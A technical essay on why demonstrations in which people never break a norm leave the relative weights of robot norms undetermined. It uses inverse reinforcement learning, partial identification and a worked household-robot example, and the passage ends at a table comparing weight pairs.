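# Why Demonstrations Without Norm Conflicts Leave Norm Weights Undetermined

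## Norms, violation costs and learning from demonstrations

Robots that work around people have to follow rules beyond the job itself. A cleaning robot, for example, should also avoid hurting anyone, avoid damaging itself and stay quiet while somebody is on the telephone. People have many such rules, perhaps too many for a programmer to write down, and the rules vary between cultures and over time. Kasenberg (2018), in *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains*, gives both facts as reasons for robots to learn the rules, partly by watching how people behave. But a robot that has only seen people keep all of their rules can't tell from watching which breach is worse, and it needs to know this if it ever has to break one.

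### Norms, violation counts and weights

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to do or not do something in a given context, provided that enough people in a community follow the instruction and demand that others follow it too. This demand distinguishes norms from habits. Queuing is a norm because people insist that others do it, while putting milk in coffee is only a common habit. The demand varies in strength, and English has terms for it ranging from "frowned upon" to "forbidden".

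Planning software needs a simple definition of a norm, so here a norm is a rule of conduct that a path of behaviour (a sequence of situations and actions) either keeps or breaks. Examples are "do not cross the rug" and "never leave the shop with something you have not paid for".

A path can break the same norm more than once, so each norm has a violation count, which is zero when the path keeps the norm. Researchers count violations in different ways. In *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019) count objects, so a robot that walks out with two unpaid items has twice broken the rule against stealing. Kasenberg's 2018 definition counts the fewest time steps that would have to be cut from the path for the rest to satisfy the norm. In *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, Wongpiromsarn (2026) allows any non-negative number that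 measures the degree of violation, which suits rules such as keeping a three-second gap to the next car.

The norm weight, or violation cost, is the number charged for each violation. A larger weight means a worse breach. If *n₁* is the number of times a path breaks norm 1, *w₁* is the weight of norm 1, and so on, then

total cost of a path = effort + *w₁n₁* + *w₂n₂* + …

where effort stands for the time, distance or energy the path uses up. A well-behaved agent picks the available path with the lowest total. The effort term also fixes the units. Without it, multiplying every weight by ten would change no decision; with it, a weight of 5 means that one violation is as bad as five units of effort.

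Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, used only violation costs, with no effort term. They gave a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot four norms and set the weights by hand: 1 for keeping all rooms clean, 5 for not talking to people who are already speaking, 200 for avoiding damage to itself and 40,000 for letting no human come to harm. In one scenario, the robot finds a puddle that would damage it if it tried to vacuum, but that will dry up in three time steps. Waiting leaves the floor dirty for those three steps. With each later step discounted by a further one per cent, the violation cost of waiting is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99², or about 2.97, compared with 200 for the damage, so the robot waits.

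### Trade-offs and strict priority

Weights allow trade-offs between norms. If one norm has weight 10 and another has weight 1, breaking the heavier norm once is preferable to breaking the lighter one eleven times. Some people think such trade-offs are wrong in principle for certain pairs of norms. They would say, for example, that no number of late deliveries justifies running somebody over. A strict priority ordering captures that view by ranking the norms so that avoiding violations of a lower norm never justifies breaking a higher one. The agent first minimizes violations of the top norm, then uses the second norm to choose among the remaining paths, and continues down the list.

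Kasenberg and colleagues illustrate strict priority with a shopping robot. Its user wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but the robot can afford only one. It has a rule to bring back everything the user wants and a higher-ranked rule against stealing. It buys the glasses and leaves the watch, and it would do the same however much weight its designers put on the user's wishes, because the system uses weights only to compare norms of equal rank. Wongpiromsarn uses a more general structure called a rulebook, which is a set of rules with a stated priority structure. It reduces to ordinary weighted costs if all the rules share one rank, and to strict priority if each rule has its own rank.

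The two schemes differ less in practice than this suggests. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) proves that a weighted sum of violations orders any two decisions as strict priority does if the weights are far enough apart. The vacuum robot's weights come close to this. With the one per cent discount, a floor that stays dirty forever has a total violation cost of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, less than the 200 for one instance of damage. No amount of dirt in the simulated flat could therefore justify certain damage to the robot, even though its designers specified weights rather than a ranking. An observer who saw only the robot's choices between dirt and certain damage could not tell which scheme it used.

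### Learning from demonstrations

An environment consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available in each state, and the effects of those actions. The standard model is the Markov decision process, in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state. In the vacuum robot's environment, a state specifies where the robot and the human are, how much battery is left and where the dirt is. The actions include vacuuming, docking and moving north. Some effects are random; for example, the human changes rooms with probability 0.125 at each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. When effects are uncertain, the agent compares policies by their expected cost, which is the sum of each possible cost multiplied by its probability.

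Planning works out behaviour from given costs, while inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards or costs that would explain observed behaviour. (A cost is a negative reward.) The learner is given a set of demonstrations, which are recorded paths of behaviour by someone it assumes to act well. If it already knows the norms and can count violations, it only has to find the weights, which is easier than having to identify the norms as well. Malle and colleagues point out that people who comply with a prohibition usually give an observer nothing to see, so a learner may fail to notice that the norm exists. The difficulty with weights remains even for a learner that has a complete list of the norms.

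Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the field its basic algorithms and named its basic problem, degeneracy, in which a large set of reward functions makes the same observed behaviour optimal. In the extreme case, which *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives as an example, the reward is zero everywhere, so every behaviour is optimal, including the observed one. Ng and Russell used a heuristic to choose among the rewards that fit, preferring one that makes the observed behaviour look much better than the alternatives. This heuristic produces an answer, but the preference comes from the algorithm's designers and no observation supports it.

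Another response is to keep every solution that fits the demonstrations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes the feasible reward set, which contains all rewards under which the demonstrator's behaviour is optimal. For norms, the feasible set contains all weights under which the observed behaviour is optimal. Each path that the demonstrator could have taken but did not adds an inequality, which requires the total cost of the chosen path to be no greater than that of the rejected one.

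Suppose waiting in line for coffee takes five minutes, pushing in takes none, and a customer waits. If *w* is the weight of the norm against pushing in, measured in minutes, then waiting was at least as good as pushing in only if *w* is at least 5. The feasible set is therefore every number from 5 upwards. Zero is excluded because the learner knows that waiting is a nuisance, and a norm with no weight wouldn't explain why the customer waited. Malle and colleagues similarly note that behaviour that disadvantages the person is a sign that a norm is at work. But the demonstration sets no upper limit on the weight, which could be 6 or 6 million.

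### Too little data, and data of the wrong kind

Whether watching more customers would help depends on the kind of ignorance involved. Economists have long distinguished statistical imprecision, which comes from having a finite sample and shrinks as the sample grows, from identification problems, which persist however large the sample gets. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, traces the formal distinction to Tjalling Koopmans in 1949. Koopmans separated the two by supposing that the researcher already knows the full probability distribution from which the observations come, and asking what would still be unknown.

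Manski's example is a survey that some people do not answer. If the researcher does not know why they don't answer, the average for the whole population remains uncertain at any sample size, because a larger survey also has more people who don't answer. The researcher can still put limits on that average. Manski calls a quantity partially identified when the data and assumptions confine it to a set smaller than the full range of possibilities but larger than a single point.

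The weight of the queueing norm is partially identified in this sense. A single customer who waits five minutes might merely be daydreaming. Ten thousand such customers would establish that people in this café wait, but would still show only that *w* is at least 5. A longer queue that people still put up with would raise the lower limit, and a queue so long that decent people start pushing in would supply an upper one. Kim and colleagues prove that the feasible set never grows as consistent demonstrations are added. It need not shrink either, since repeated five-minute waits rule out no further values of *w*.

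Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) stress in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that such ambiguity is harmless when all the rewards compatible with the data lead to the same outcome in the intended use. A robot that only ever meets five-minute queues will queue whether its weight is 6 or 6 million. The two weights lead to different choices if the robot would have to push in to fetch help for somebody who has collapsed, because it must then weigh the queueing norm against another norm.

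### Norm conflicts and two weaker tensions

Kasenberg defines a norm conflict as a situation in which an agent has zero probability of obeying all its norms at once. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) gives the usual prescription for such cases, which is to choose the lesser evil by minimising the weighted violations. A dilemma is a norm conflict that a robot meets in deployment, where it must itself choose which norm to break.

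Kasenberg and Scheutz's vacuum robot faces a norm conflict when it finds broken glass. Vacuuming up the glass damages the robot, at a cost of 200. Leaving it there breaks the cleaning norm and endangers the human, who may walk in at any step, so even one step of delay has a cost of at least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001. Somebody who watched the robot vacuum up the glass, without knowing the weights, could infer that the damage has a lower cost than the dirt and the danger together.

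Read literally, the definition also covers a single norm that nobody could keep. In another of Kasenberg and Scheutz's scenarios, the robot's only norm is that all rooms must always be clean, but the human makes a new mess with probability 0.2 at every step. The robot is certain to fail, but its behavior gives no information about how to rank norms, because that requires a conflict between at least two of them.

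A choice between keeping a norm and saving effort, as in the café queue, looks like a norm conflict but gives weaker evidence about norm weights. The customer can keep every norm by spending time in the queue. Waiting shows that the norm is worth at least that much effort, but it doesn't show directly how the norm compares with any other.

A choice between a small risk of violating one norm and a small risk of violating another can give information about their weights. Suppose a driver joining a motorway can merge early, with a 1 per cent chance of ending up too close to the car in front, or merge late, with a 2 per cent chance of forcing the car behind to brake hard, and that both manoeuvres take equal effort. The norms do not conflict here, since the driver will very probably keep both either way. If a driver who minimises expected cost merges early, then 0.01 times the weight of the headway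 norm is at most 0.02 times the weight of the braking norm, so the headway norm weighs at most twice as much. Enough choices of this kind, at varied odds, could determine the ratio of the weights without anyone being forced to break a norm.

How much an observer can learn from such choices depends on how the driver treats risk. A driver who ranks the norms strictly and makes no allowance for small risks would accept any risk of violating the lower norm to reduce the risk of violating the higher one even slightly. Wongpiromsarn avoids this by giving each rule a threshold and treating all risks at or below it as equally acceptable. If the driver treats risk this way, an observer learns nothing about the importance of headway from a choice between two risks at or below the headway threshold.

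Demonstrations without norm conflicts can still reveal the weights, because people may show how they rank the norms when they trade one risk against another. The hard case is demonstrations in which people keep every norm, face no such trade, and at most go to some trouble to comply. Kasenberg counts norm conflicts among the things that make norms harder to learn, since the observed behaviour may be a compromise between inconsistent principles. Removing the conflicts makes the norms easier to recognise, but it also removes the occasions on which people show which norm they would give up. What can a robot infer from demonstrations like these about which norm should yield?

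## A household robot with two norms that never conflict

In this invented example, a robot shares a flat with a couple. It learns by watching one of them, here called the resident, whose partner works nights and sleeps during the day. The robot already knows the resident's two norms. Norm A is "do not cross the rug", and norm B is "do not enter the bedroom while someone sleeps". Each step she walks takes 1 unit of effort, so the weights of norms A and B, *a* and *b*, are measured in steps.

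She repeatedly makes two trips. The direct route from the kitchen to the front door takes 8 steps and crosses the rug, so she walks 12 steps to go around it. The direct route from the study to the balcony takes 10 steps through the bedroom, but while her partner is asleep she uses the corridor, which takes 16. She never breaks either norm, and neither trip makes her choose between them.

If she minimises total cost, each trip gives one inequality:

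12 ≤ 8 + *a*, so *a* ≥ 4

16 ≤ 10 + *b*, so *b* ≥ 6

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) uses similar reasoning to find rules that a robot does not yet know. Its method looks for paths that break no known rule and score better on the task than the path the demonstrator took. Any such path must break an unknown rule. In the flat, this method would reveal that something on the direct way to the front door is off limits. But it only separates permitted paths from forbidden ones, which amounts to giving the rule an infinite weight. The resident's trips are consistent with an infinite weight for the rug, but also with a weight of 4.

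The weights *a* = 5 and *b* = 7, written (5, 7), satisfy both inequalities, and so do the weights (50, 7). A robot with either pair would walk exactly as the resident does on both trips. Now suppose a tap is overflowing in the bathroom and boxes block the corridor, leaving two equally long routes, one across the rug and the other through the bedroom where somebody is sleeping. The robot crosses the rug if its weights are (5, 7), for a penalty of 5 rather than 7, but goes through the bedroom if they are (50, 7), for a penalty of 7 rather than 50. Housework can easily produce such conflicts. *RobotValues* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, builds its scenarios from chores such as cooking, cleaning and fetching, and each scenario includes a decision that sensible onlookers might disagree about.

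### Why the longer detour does not settle the ranking

The robot's lower limit for each norm is the longest detour the resident has had occasion to make for it. So far, that is 4 extra steps for norm A (the rug) and 6 for norm B (the bedroom). These numbers depend on the floor plan, so they don't show that the bedroom matters more to her. If she moved the sofa so that going around the rug took 30 extra steps, she might walk all 30. The lower limits would then be 30 for norm A and 6 for norm B, although her values had not changed.

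The two lower limits do favour B slightly. We can calculate by how much if we assume that all pairs of weights up to 100 are equally likely before the robot sees anything. The feasible set is then a rectangle measuring 96 by 94, with an area of 9,024. Norm A outranks norm B where *a* is larger than *b*, which is a right-angled triangle with two sides of 94 and an area of 4,418. A therefore outranks B in 49 per cent of the feasible set, so the resident's two additional steps for the bedroom have moved the probability about one percentage point from 50 per cent.

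Even the 49 per cent figure depends on assumptions that the trips give no evidence for. If the upper limit is 10 instead of 100, A outranks B in a third of the feasible set, and if it is 1,000, the share is 49.9 per cent. If the robot treats equal ratios as equally likely, so that a weight between 5 and 10 is as likely as one between 50 and 100, the figure is 44 per cent. Both rankings remain possible under each of these assumptions.

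### Why every ranking survives

The same thing happens with any number of norms and any number of demonstrations, as long as the demonstrator never breaks a norm. Let *E* be the effort of the path she takes and *E′* the effort of a path she rejects. Let *n₁′* be the number of times the rejected path breaks norm 1, *n₂′* the number of times it breaks norm 2, and so on. Her own path breaks nothing, so its total cost is just *E*. It is the better path only if

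*E* ≤ *E′* + *w₁n₁′* + *w₂n₂′* + …

which rearranges to

*w₁n₁′* + *w₂n₂′* + … ≥ *E* − *E′*

The right-hand side is the extra effort she accepted. The left-hand side is a sum of weights multiplied by violation counts, none of which are negative. Demonstrations without violations give only inequalities of this form. Raising a weight never lowers the left-hand side, so weights that fit the demonstrations still fit after any of those weights is raised.

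Every strict ranking therefore has weights that fit. Let *M* be the largest weight in any set that fits. For any order of the norms, we can give the lowest norm the weight *M* + 1, the next *M* + 2, and so on. Each norm now weighs more than before, so all the inequalities still hold, and the weights follow the chosen order. For example, if the original weights are (5, 7), then *M* is 7. The new weights can be (9, 8), which puts A first, or (8, 9), which puts B first, and both fit the resident's trips. Ten norms have 3,628,800 possible orders, and demonstrations without violations exclude none of them. This is true however many trips the robot has watched and however long the detours were.

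Suppose that on a third trip the only shortcut crosses both the rug and the bedroom, and the resident walks 15 extra steps to avoid it. Then *a* + *b* must be at least 15. This rules out (5, 7) but allows both (5, 10), which gives B more weight, and (9, 6), which gives A more weight. The robot still can't tell how the combined weight is divided between the two norms.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) found a similar ambiguity in simulation in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. Their algorithm infers what a person cares about from how she left a room. In one test, a toy train was still running and one of two batteries was gone. The algorithm inferred both that the person, Alice, wanted the train to run and that she disliked batteries, because either preference would explain the scene almost equally well.

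A result about self-driving cars also shows why the resident's demonstrations don't rule out any ranking of her norms. Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, grade a car's possible trajectories by which rules they satisfy. Three rules give eight grades. A trajectory that satisfies all three gets the top grade, one that breaks only the least important rule gets the second, and one that breaks all three gets the eighth. Reordering the rules changes the grades in between, but under all six orders a trajectory that breaks no rules gets the top grade. The resident can always take a path that breaks neither of her norms, and she always does, as she would under any ranking of them.

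### Weights that imitate strict priority

The proof gives weights that rank the norms in any order, but enough violations of a lighter norm can still outweigh a violation of a heavier one. Spacing the weights widely prevents this. Linguists use the same device to compare grammars that rank constraints on sentences strictly with grammars that give them numerical weights. *Harmonic Grammar, Optimality Theory, and Syntax Learnability* (2017), a study of Czech word order, notes that the weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on can reproduce a strict ranking. Each of these weights is greater than the sum of all the smaller ones, as 8 is greater than 1 + 2 + 4. With closer weights, several minor constraints can together outweigh a major one.

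Doubling is enough only if no path breaks the same norm twice, since two violations at weight 4 equal one at weight 8. If a path can break each norm up to *K* times, each weight must be at least *K* + 1 times the one below it. The lowest weight must also be larger than any possible saving of effort. Suppose that no path in the flat breaks either norm more than three times and that no shortcut saves more than 24 steps. Weights of 25 and 100 are then far enough apart, because three violations of the lighter norm plus 24 steps of effort add up to 99, which is less than one violation of the heavier norm.

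With weights (25, 100), the robot behaves as if B had strict priority over A, and with (100, 25) this priority is reversed. Both pairs are above the lower limits of 4 and 6, so the resident's trips fit strict priority in either direction as well as they fit ordinary trade-offs.

For the vacuum robot that Kasenberg and Scheutz designed, no amount of dirt could justify certain damage to the robot, but the norm weights are not quite far enough apart for strict priority. In one scenario, the robot can warn a person about broken glass only by interrupting a telephone call. If it warns the person and leaves the glass where it is, the expected penalty is 3.96 for the interruption plus 100 for a floor that stays dirty forever. The total of 103.96 is less than the 200 for damage to the robot, so the robot interrupts and does not vacuum. But a robot that talked over people at every step forever would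 accumulate a penalty of 5/(1 − 0.99) = 500, so avoiding enough rudeness could in principle justify damage.

Veer and colleagues deliberately space the weights widely so that a car can plan with a single score instead of checking every combination of rules. They count each rule only as satisfied or not, and the reward for satisfying it is a power of a number slightly above 2. They use 2.01 in their experiments, so the rewards for three rules would be about 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01. A small extra term breaks ties and can vary by at most 2.01. The two lower rules and the tie-breaker therefore add up to at most 8.06, slightly less than the top rule's 8.12. Engineers who already know the ranking can calculate suitable weights this way without any data.

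This technique works only if violations have a smallest size, as they do when they come in whole units. If they vary by degree, as when norm A measures how much of a foot is on the rug, a tiny violation of the higher norm may receive a smaller penalty than a large violation of the lower one, whatever fixed weights are used. *Lexicographic Descent* points out that the spacing required depends on the two decisions being compared, and that in general no finite spacing is enough for every pair.

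### When the compliant path is also the shortest

The resident's detours at least show that her norms have some weight. Suppose instead that the rug lies along a wall, so that reaching the front door takes 8 steps if she avoids the rug and 10 if she crosses it. The inequality becomes 8 ≤ 10 + *a*, or *a* ≥ −2. Every non-negative weight satisfies this, including zero, so someone without the norm would take the same route.

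Shah and colleagues simulated a robot that learns under these conditions. In one room, a vase stands in the middle of the floor and Alice has evidently walked around it. The robot infers that broken vases are bad and goes around the vase too. In a second room, the vase is nowhere near Alice's shortest path, but it is in the robot's path. The robot breaks it, because the algorithm returns a single best estimate for each weight and, without evidence about the vase, that estimate stays close to zero. A robot that kept the whole feasible set of weights would instead treat the vase's value as unknown, anywhere from worthless to priceless.

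The robot in the second room knew where Alice had started. When Shah and colleagues withheld her starting point, the algorithm had to consider starting points from which she would have needed to avoid the vase. How much a learner can infer from a demonstration depends on what it believes the demonstrator could have done instead.

*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) makes the same point about starting positions with a six-cell grid. Some cells are white and one is grey, and the demonstrator prefers to avoid the grey one. A demonstration from one starting cell shows that grey is no better than white, but they could still be equally good. In a demonstration from the top right corner, the demonstrator has more reason to enter the grey cell and still avoids it. This demonstration is as informative as seeing what the demonstrator would do from every cell.

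### Effort as a common unit

The proof fails as soon as the demonstrator chooses a path that breaks a norm, which can happen without any norm conflict. Suppose that one morning a drying rack is in the way, so that avoiding the rug would take 17 steps instead of 12. The direct way still takes 8, and the resident crosses the rug. She could have kept both norms by walking 9 more steps, so the norms did not conflict. Her choice gives an inequality with the weight on the other side:

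8 + *a* ≤ 17, so *a* ≤ 9

Later that week decorators are painting the corridor. The only way to avoid the bedroom is through the yard, which adds 20 steps, and she takes it, so *b* is at least 20. Norm A is worth at most 9 steps, so B outranks A. She has never had to choose between the rug and the bedroom, but her routes let us compare each norm with a number of extra steps.

The table shows how much each observation contributes, again assuming that all pairs of weights up to 100 are equally likely at the start.

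| What the robot has seen | Weights that fit | Share of the feasible set in which A outranks B |
|---|---|---|
| Detours of 4 steps for A and 6 for B | *a* ≥ 4, *b* ≥ 6 | 49% |
| The same, and the 20-step detour for B | *a* ≥ 4, *b* ≥ 20 | 42% |
| Detours of 4 and 6, and crossing the rug to save 9 steps | 4 ≤ *a* ≤ 9, *b* ≥ 6 | 1% |
| All of these | 4 ≤ *a* ≤ 9, *b* ≥ 20 | 0% |

A very long detour for the bedroom changes little by itself, because *a* can still be larger, whereas the single crossing of the rug changes far more. The 1 per cent in the third row depends on the arbitrary limit of 100, and weights such as (8, 7) still fit there. In the last row the ranking follows from the inequalities alone, and any detour of more than 9 steps for the bedroom would have been enough to establish it.

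Babies seem to make this kind of inference about what other people want. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, showed 24 infants an animated character that could jump over a barrier to reach either of two other characters. It jumped a low barrier but refused a medium one for the first, and jumped the medium barrier but refused a high one for the second. The first was therefore worth less to it than the effort of a medium jump, and the second was worth at least that much.

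The character then stood on level ground between the two targets and chose one. Infants looked for 28.4 seconds on average when it chose the first target and 21.8 seconds when it chose the second. Researchers take longer looking as a sign of surprise, so the infants apparently expected the character to prefer the target it had worked harder to reach. The result held when Liu and colleagues replaced the barriers with ramps and then with gaps, which suggests that the infants were tracking effort in general rather than height or distance. But the infants always saw refusals as well as jumps, so the experiments don't test whether infants would rank two goals from accepted efforts alone. Doing so would be the same mistake as ranking B above A because 6 is larger than 4.

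The robot may not know how tiring the resident finds a step. *The naïve utility calculus* proposes that human observers face the same problem and infer costs and rewards jointly from what people do. The robot doesn't need an exact figure to rank the two norms. If every step costs *s* units, then *a* is at most 9*s* and *b* is at least 20*s*, so B ranks higher for any positive *s*. But the ranking does depend on *s* staying the same. If the resident was carrying heavy shopping when she crossed the rug, and each step then cost her three times the usual *s*, *a* could be as high as 27*s*. Since *b* might be only 20*s*, the ranking would no longer follow.

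### Choices between risks

As with the driver joining the motorway, a choice between risks can reveal something about the weights even when nobody breaks a norm and nobody saves any steps. In a second flat, another robot has seen a different resident make detours of 4 and 6 steps and nothing more. This resident now has to carry a tall stack of plates along one of two equally long routes. One has a 1 per cent chance that she will stumble through the bedroom door, and the other a 2 per cent chance that she will step on the rug. She takes the route past the bedroom, and nothing goes wrong. If she minimises expected cost,

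0.01*b* ≤ 0.02*a*, so *b* ≤ 2*a*

Norm B therefore weighs at most twice as much as norm A. The general proof does not apply here because it requires a chosen path with no chance of a violation. No violation took place, but the expected number of violations of B on this resident's route is 0.01. Raising *b* therefore increases the expected penalty of her route, until another route becomes the better choice.

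*Dangerous Ground*, a study of one-year-olds, uses scenes with a similar structure. Infants watch an agent do dangerous things and succeed every time. Even though nothing bad happens, the danger the agent accepts is evidence of how much it values its goal.

This choice does not rank the two norms, because the pairs (5, 7) and (50, 7) order them differently and both satisfy *b* ≤ 2*a*. With weights up to 100, the choice raises the share of the feasible set in which A outranks B from 49 to 64 per cent. She may have taken the route past the bedroom because she cares less about it, or only because the risk there was half as large. To rank the norms, the robot has to see her accept a risk to one norm that is at least as large as the risk to the other. If on another day she accepts a 3 per cent risk to A to avoid a 2 per cent risk to B, then *b* is at least 1.5 times *a*, so B outranks A. Together,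 the two choices put the ratio of *b* to *a* between 1.5 and 2.

Because the routes are equally long, effort cancels out of these comparisons. The robot can therefore use them to rank norms even for a person who would never break a norm to save effort. But it must know the odds as she saw them. If she believed that both risks were 1 per cent, her first choice would mean that *b* was no larger than *a*.

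### Where the assumptions fail

The inferences about the two flats assume that penalties for effort and violations add up, that the weights stay the same from one occasion to the next, and that people will trade effort against norms. The proof that every ranking remains possible requires only that a path without violations is penalized just for its effort, and that raising a weight never reduces the penalty for a violation. Upper limits depend far more on the first three assumptions. The first resident crossed the rug once to save 9 steps, which gives an upper limit on the penalty for one crossing. If a second crossing with muddy shoes would bother her ten times as much, we can infer little from that limit about the penalty for two.

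Some people will give up money to follow a norm even when it is pointless. In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) had online participants move a circle to a red traffic light and then on to a finishing line. Each participant started with 20 units of money and lost one every second. The stated rule was to wait for the green light, but jumping the light hurt nobody and carried no penalty. Among participants who had first answered questions about what waiting would cost them, 58 per cent waited. Across the experiments, following the rule cost people about half of what they could have earned. That sum is a lower limit on the weight the rule had for those who waited, and roughly an upper limit for those who went through on red. If a robot took an upper limit for one norm from an impatient person and a lower limit for another norm from a patient person, it could rank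 the two norms in a way that neither person does.

The same experiments give reasons to doubt that weights stay fixed. When participants could see six others on the screen jumping the light, 55 per cent waited, compared with 77 per cent of those who saw nobody else. In a version with penalties, raising the chance of punishment from 10 to 90 per cent increased the share who waited from 62 to 78 per cent. A detour may therefore reflect both the norm and the fear of being caught, and a robot that attributed all of it to the norm would set its lower limit too high. However, Gächter and colleagues cite an experiment with a similar task in which people's tendency to follow the rule held steady over a month. Weights may stay fairly constant until the surroundings change.

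In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (2022), Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues argue that the mind constructs moral weights afresh for each situation. They asked people how many civilians a country should sacrifice to save soldiers in an invented war, and varied the numbers over 21 scenarios. Many people chose compromises, and their answers met a strict standard of consistency. This is good evidence that people can weigh one moral value against another. But on this theory the weights depend on details, such as whether the civilians had supported the war, so weights from one situation need not hold in the next. Joshua Greene and Fiery Cushman have suggested that some moral demands can't be traded off. The compromises count against that view for this dilemma, though they don't show that every norm can be traded off.

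*Robots in the moral loop* also reports from earlier research that framing and time pressure can change moral judgments, and that people resist some comparisons because they consider them taboo. A robot in the flat would learn its weights from someone walking calmly to the balcony, but it might need them under time pressure, such as when water is coming through the ceiling.

As with the motorway driver, what a robot can infer from a choice between risks also depends on how the person treats small chances. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) describes three policies for someone who gives one consideration strict priority over another. Under the first, any chance of violating the higher norm decides the choice. The second applies the priority only when a violation is certain, and the third applies it when the probability of a violation exceeds some threshold.

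Suppose the resident with the plates ranks her norms strictly. If she follows the first policy, we can conclude from her one choice that A has priority, because otherwise she would have accepted any risk to the rug to protect the bedroom. If she follows the second policy, or the third with a threshold of 5 per cent, we learn nothing about her priority from the choice.

Huemer finds serious faults in all three policies, which makes it hard to guess which one a sensible person would follow. The first forbids nearly everything, because nearly every act has some chance of violating something. Under the second, the priority almost never applies, because almost nothing is certain. The third can permit each of two acts but forbid doing both. With a threshold of 5 per cent, two errands that each carry a 3 per cent risk are acceptable one at a time, but the chance of at least one violation from doing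 both is 5.9 per cent. A robot would therefore conclude that she had respected her threshold if it judged each errand separately, but not if it judged the whole day together.

Informative demonstrations can expose a false assumption. Suppose the resident of the first flat, whose weight for A is at most 9, also took the 1 per cent risk to B over the 2 per cent risk to A. Then *b* could be at most 18, but her trip through the yard requires at least 20. No weights fit, so either she made a mistake or one of the assumptions is wrong. If she instead always takes the shortest path that keeps every norm, high enough weights will always explain what she did, so the robot could watch her for years without finding a contradiction, even if its assumptions are wrong.

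## What general theorems say demonstrations leave open

The flat has two norms and a handful of routes, but researchers have also worked out what demonstrations leave open in any Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, including those where actions have random effects. Most of these results allow the reward to take any form, whereas a robot that already knows the norms only has to learn a few weights. Knowing the norms therefore removes some, but not all, of the ambiguity these results describe.

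### The behavioural equivalence class

Brown and Niekum use the name behavioural equivalence class for the set of weights that make a policy optimal. It is the feasible set again, but for a whole policy, which gives an action for every state, rather than for a few observed paths. The formula goes back to Ng and Russell. Let *μ₁*(*s*, *a*) be the expected number of violations of norm 1 if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows the policy, with later violations discounted. The policy is optimal if, for every state *s*, every action *a* that it may take there and every alternative *b*,

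*w₁*[*μ₁*(*s*, *b*) − *μ₁*(*s*, *a*)] + *w₂*[*μ₂*(*s*, *b*) − *μ₂*(*s*, *a*)] + … ≥ 0

The left-hand side is the extra cost of taking *b* once and then returning to the policy. Checking single departures is enough, because a policy that no single departure improves is optimal. Effort can be one of the counts, with its weight fixed at 1. (Brown and Niekum work with rewards rather than costs, so their formula has the opposite signs.)

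Each inequality limits the possible weights to a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. The behavioural equivalence class is the region that all the half-spaces share. Demonstrations supply inequalities only for the states in which the demonstrator acted, so they often leave a region larger than the equivalence class.

The six-cell grid shows how much larger the class is. The grid has two rows of three cells, with the exit at the top left, a grey cell in the middle of the top row, and white cells everywhere else. Let *p* be the penalty for a step in a white cell and *q* the penalty for a step in the grey one, with each later step discounted by a further 10 per cent. From the top right corner, the total penalty is *p* + 0.9*q* + 0.81*p* for the route straight through the grey cell and about 4.095*p* for the route around it through the bottom row. The demonstrator goes around,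 so *q* is at least 2.539*p*. The only other condition for belonging to the class is that *p* is not negative, since otherwise the agent would linger in the white cells to collect reward.

If the demonstrator starts in the bottom row instead, the routes through the grey cell and past it are equally long, and the demonstration shows only that *q* ≥ *p* ≥ 0. Starting from the top right, a robot that settled on *p* = *q* = 1 would go straight through the grey cell, although the demonstrator would go around, because the robot would calculate a cost of 2.71 for going through and 4.10 for going around.

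Brown and Niekum state that a learner loses nothing by using any weights in the full policy's class, provided the weights do not give every cell the same reward. This holds only if the robot breaks ties as the demonstrator does. The costs *p* = 0 and *q* = 1 satisfy both inequalities, but a robot with these costs could pace the white cells forever, because pacing would be as good as leaving. If the true costs were 1 and 3, pacing would cost 10, compared with 4.10 for the demonstrator's route from the top right.

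The volume of the class is also a poor measure of how much a learner has learned. An earlier algorithm by Maya Cakmak and Manuel Lopes picked demonstrations that shrank this volume. But if a demonstrator uses two equally good actions in the same state, the two resulting inequalities combine into an equation. The class is then flat, so it has no volume, even though it may still contain infinitely many weights that lead to different behaviour elsewhere. On random 9 × 9 grids, Brown and Niekum found that learners taught by Cakmak and Lopes's algorithm chose a wrong action in 19 to 31 per cent of states, depending on how many points the algorithm sampled to estimate the volume. When Brown and Niekum instead picked demonstrations to cover every inequality, learners chose a wrong action in fewer than 1 per cent of states.

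### When ambiguity is harmless

Skalse and colleagues give a test that applies to any kind of data and any use of the learned reward. Ambiguity about the reward is harmless if any two rewards that would produce the same data, however much the learner collected, would also lead the robot to behave the same way. In symbols, if *f*(*R*) is the data that reward *R* produces and *g*(*R*) is the resulting behaviour, then *f*(*R₁*) = *f*(*R₂*) must imply *g*(*R₁*) = *g*(*R₂*).

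Three pairs of weights for the rug (*a*) and the bedroom (*b*) show how the test works in the flat.

| Weights (*a*, *b*) | The two ordinary trips | The overflowing tap, with the corridor blocked |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 7) | Crosses the rug, avoids the bedroom | Crosses the rug |
| (5, 7) | Breaks neither norm | Crosses the rug |
| (50, 7) | Breaks neither norm | Goes through the bedroom |

The ordinary trips put (5, 7) and (50, 7) in one group, which is harmless for a robot that only repeats those trips but not for one that has to reach the tap.

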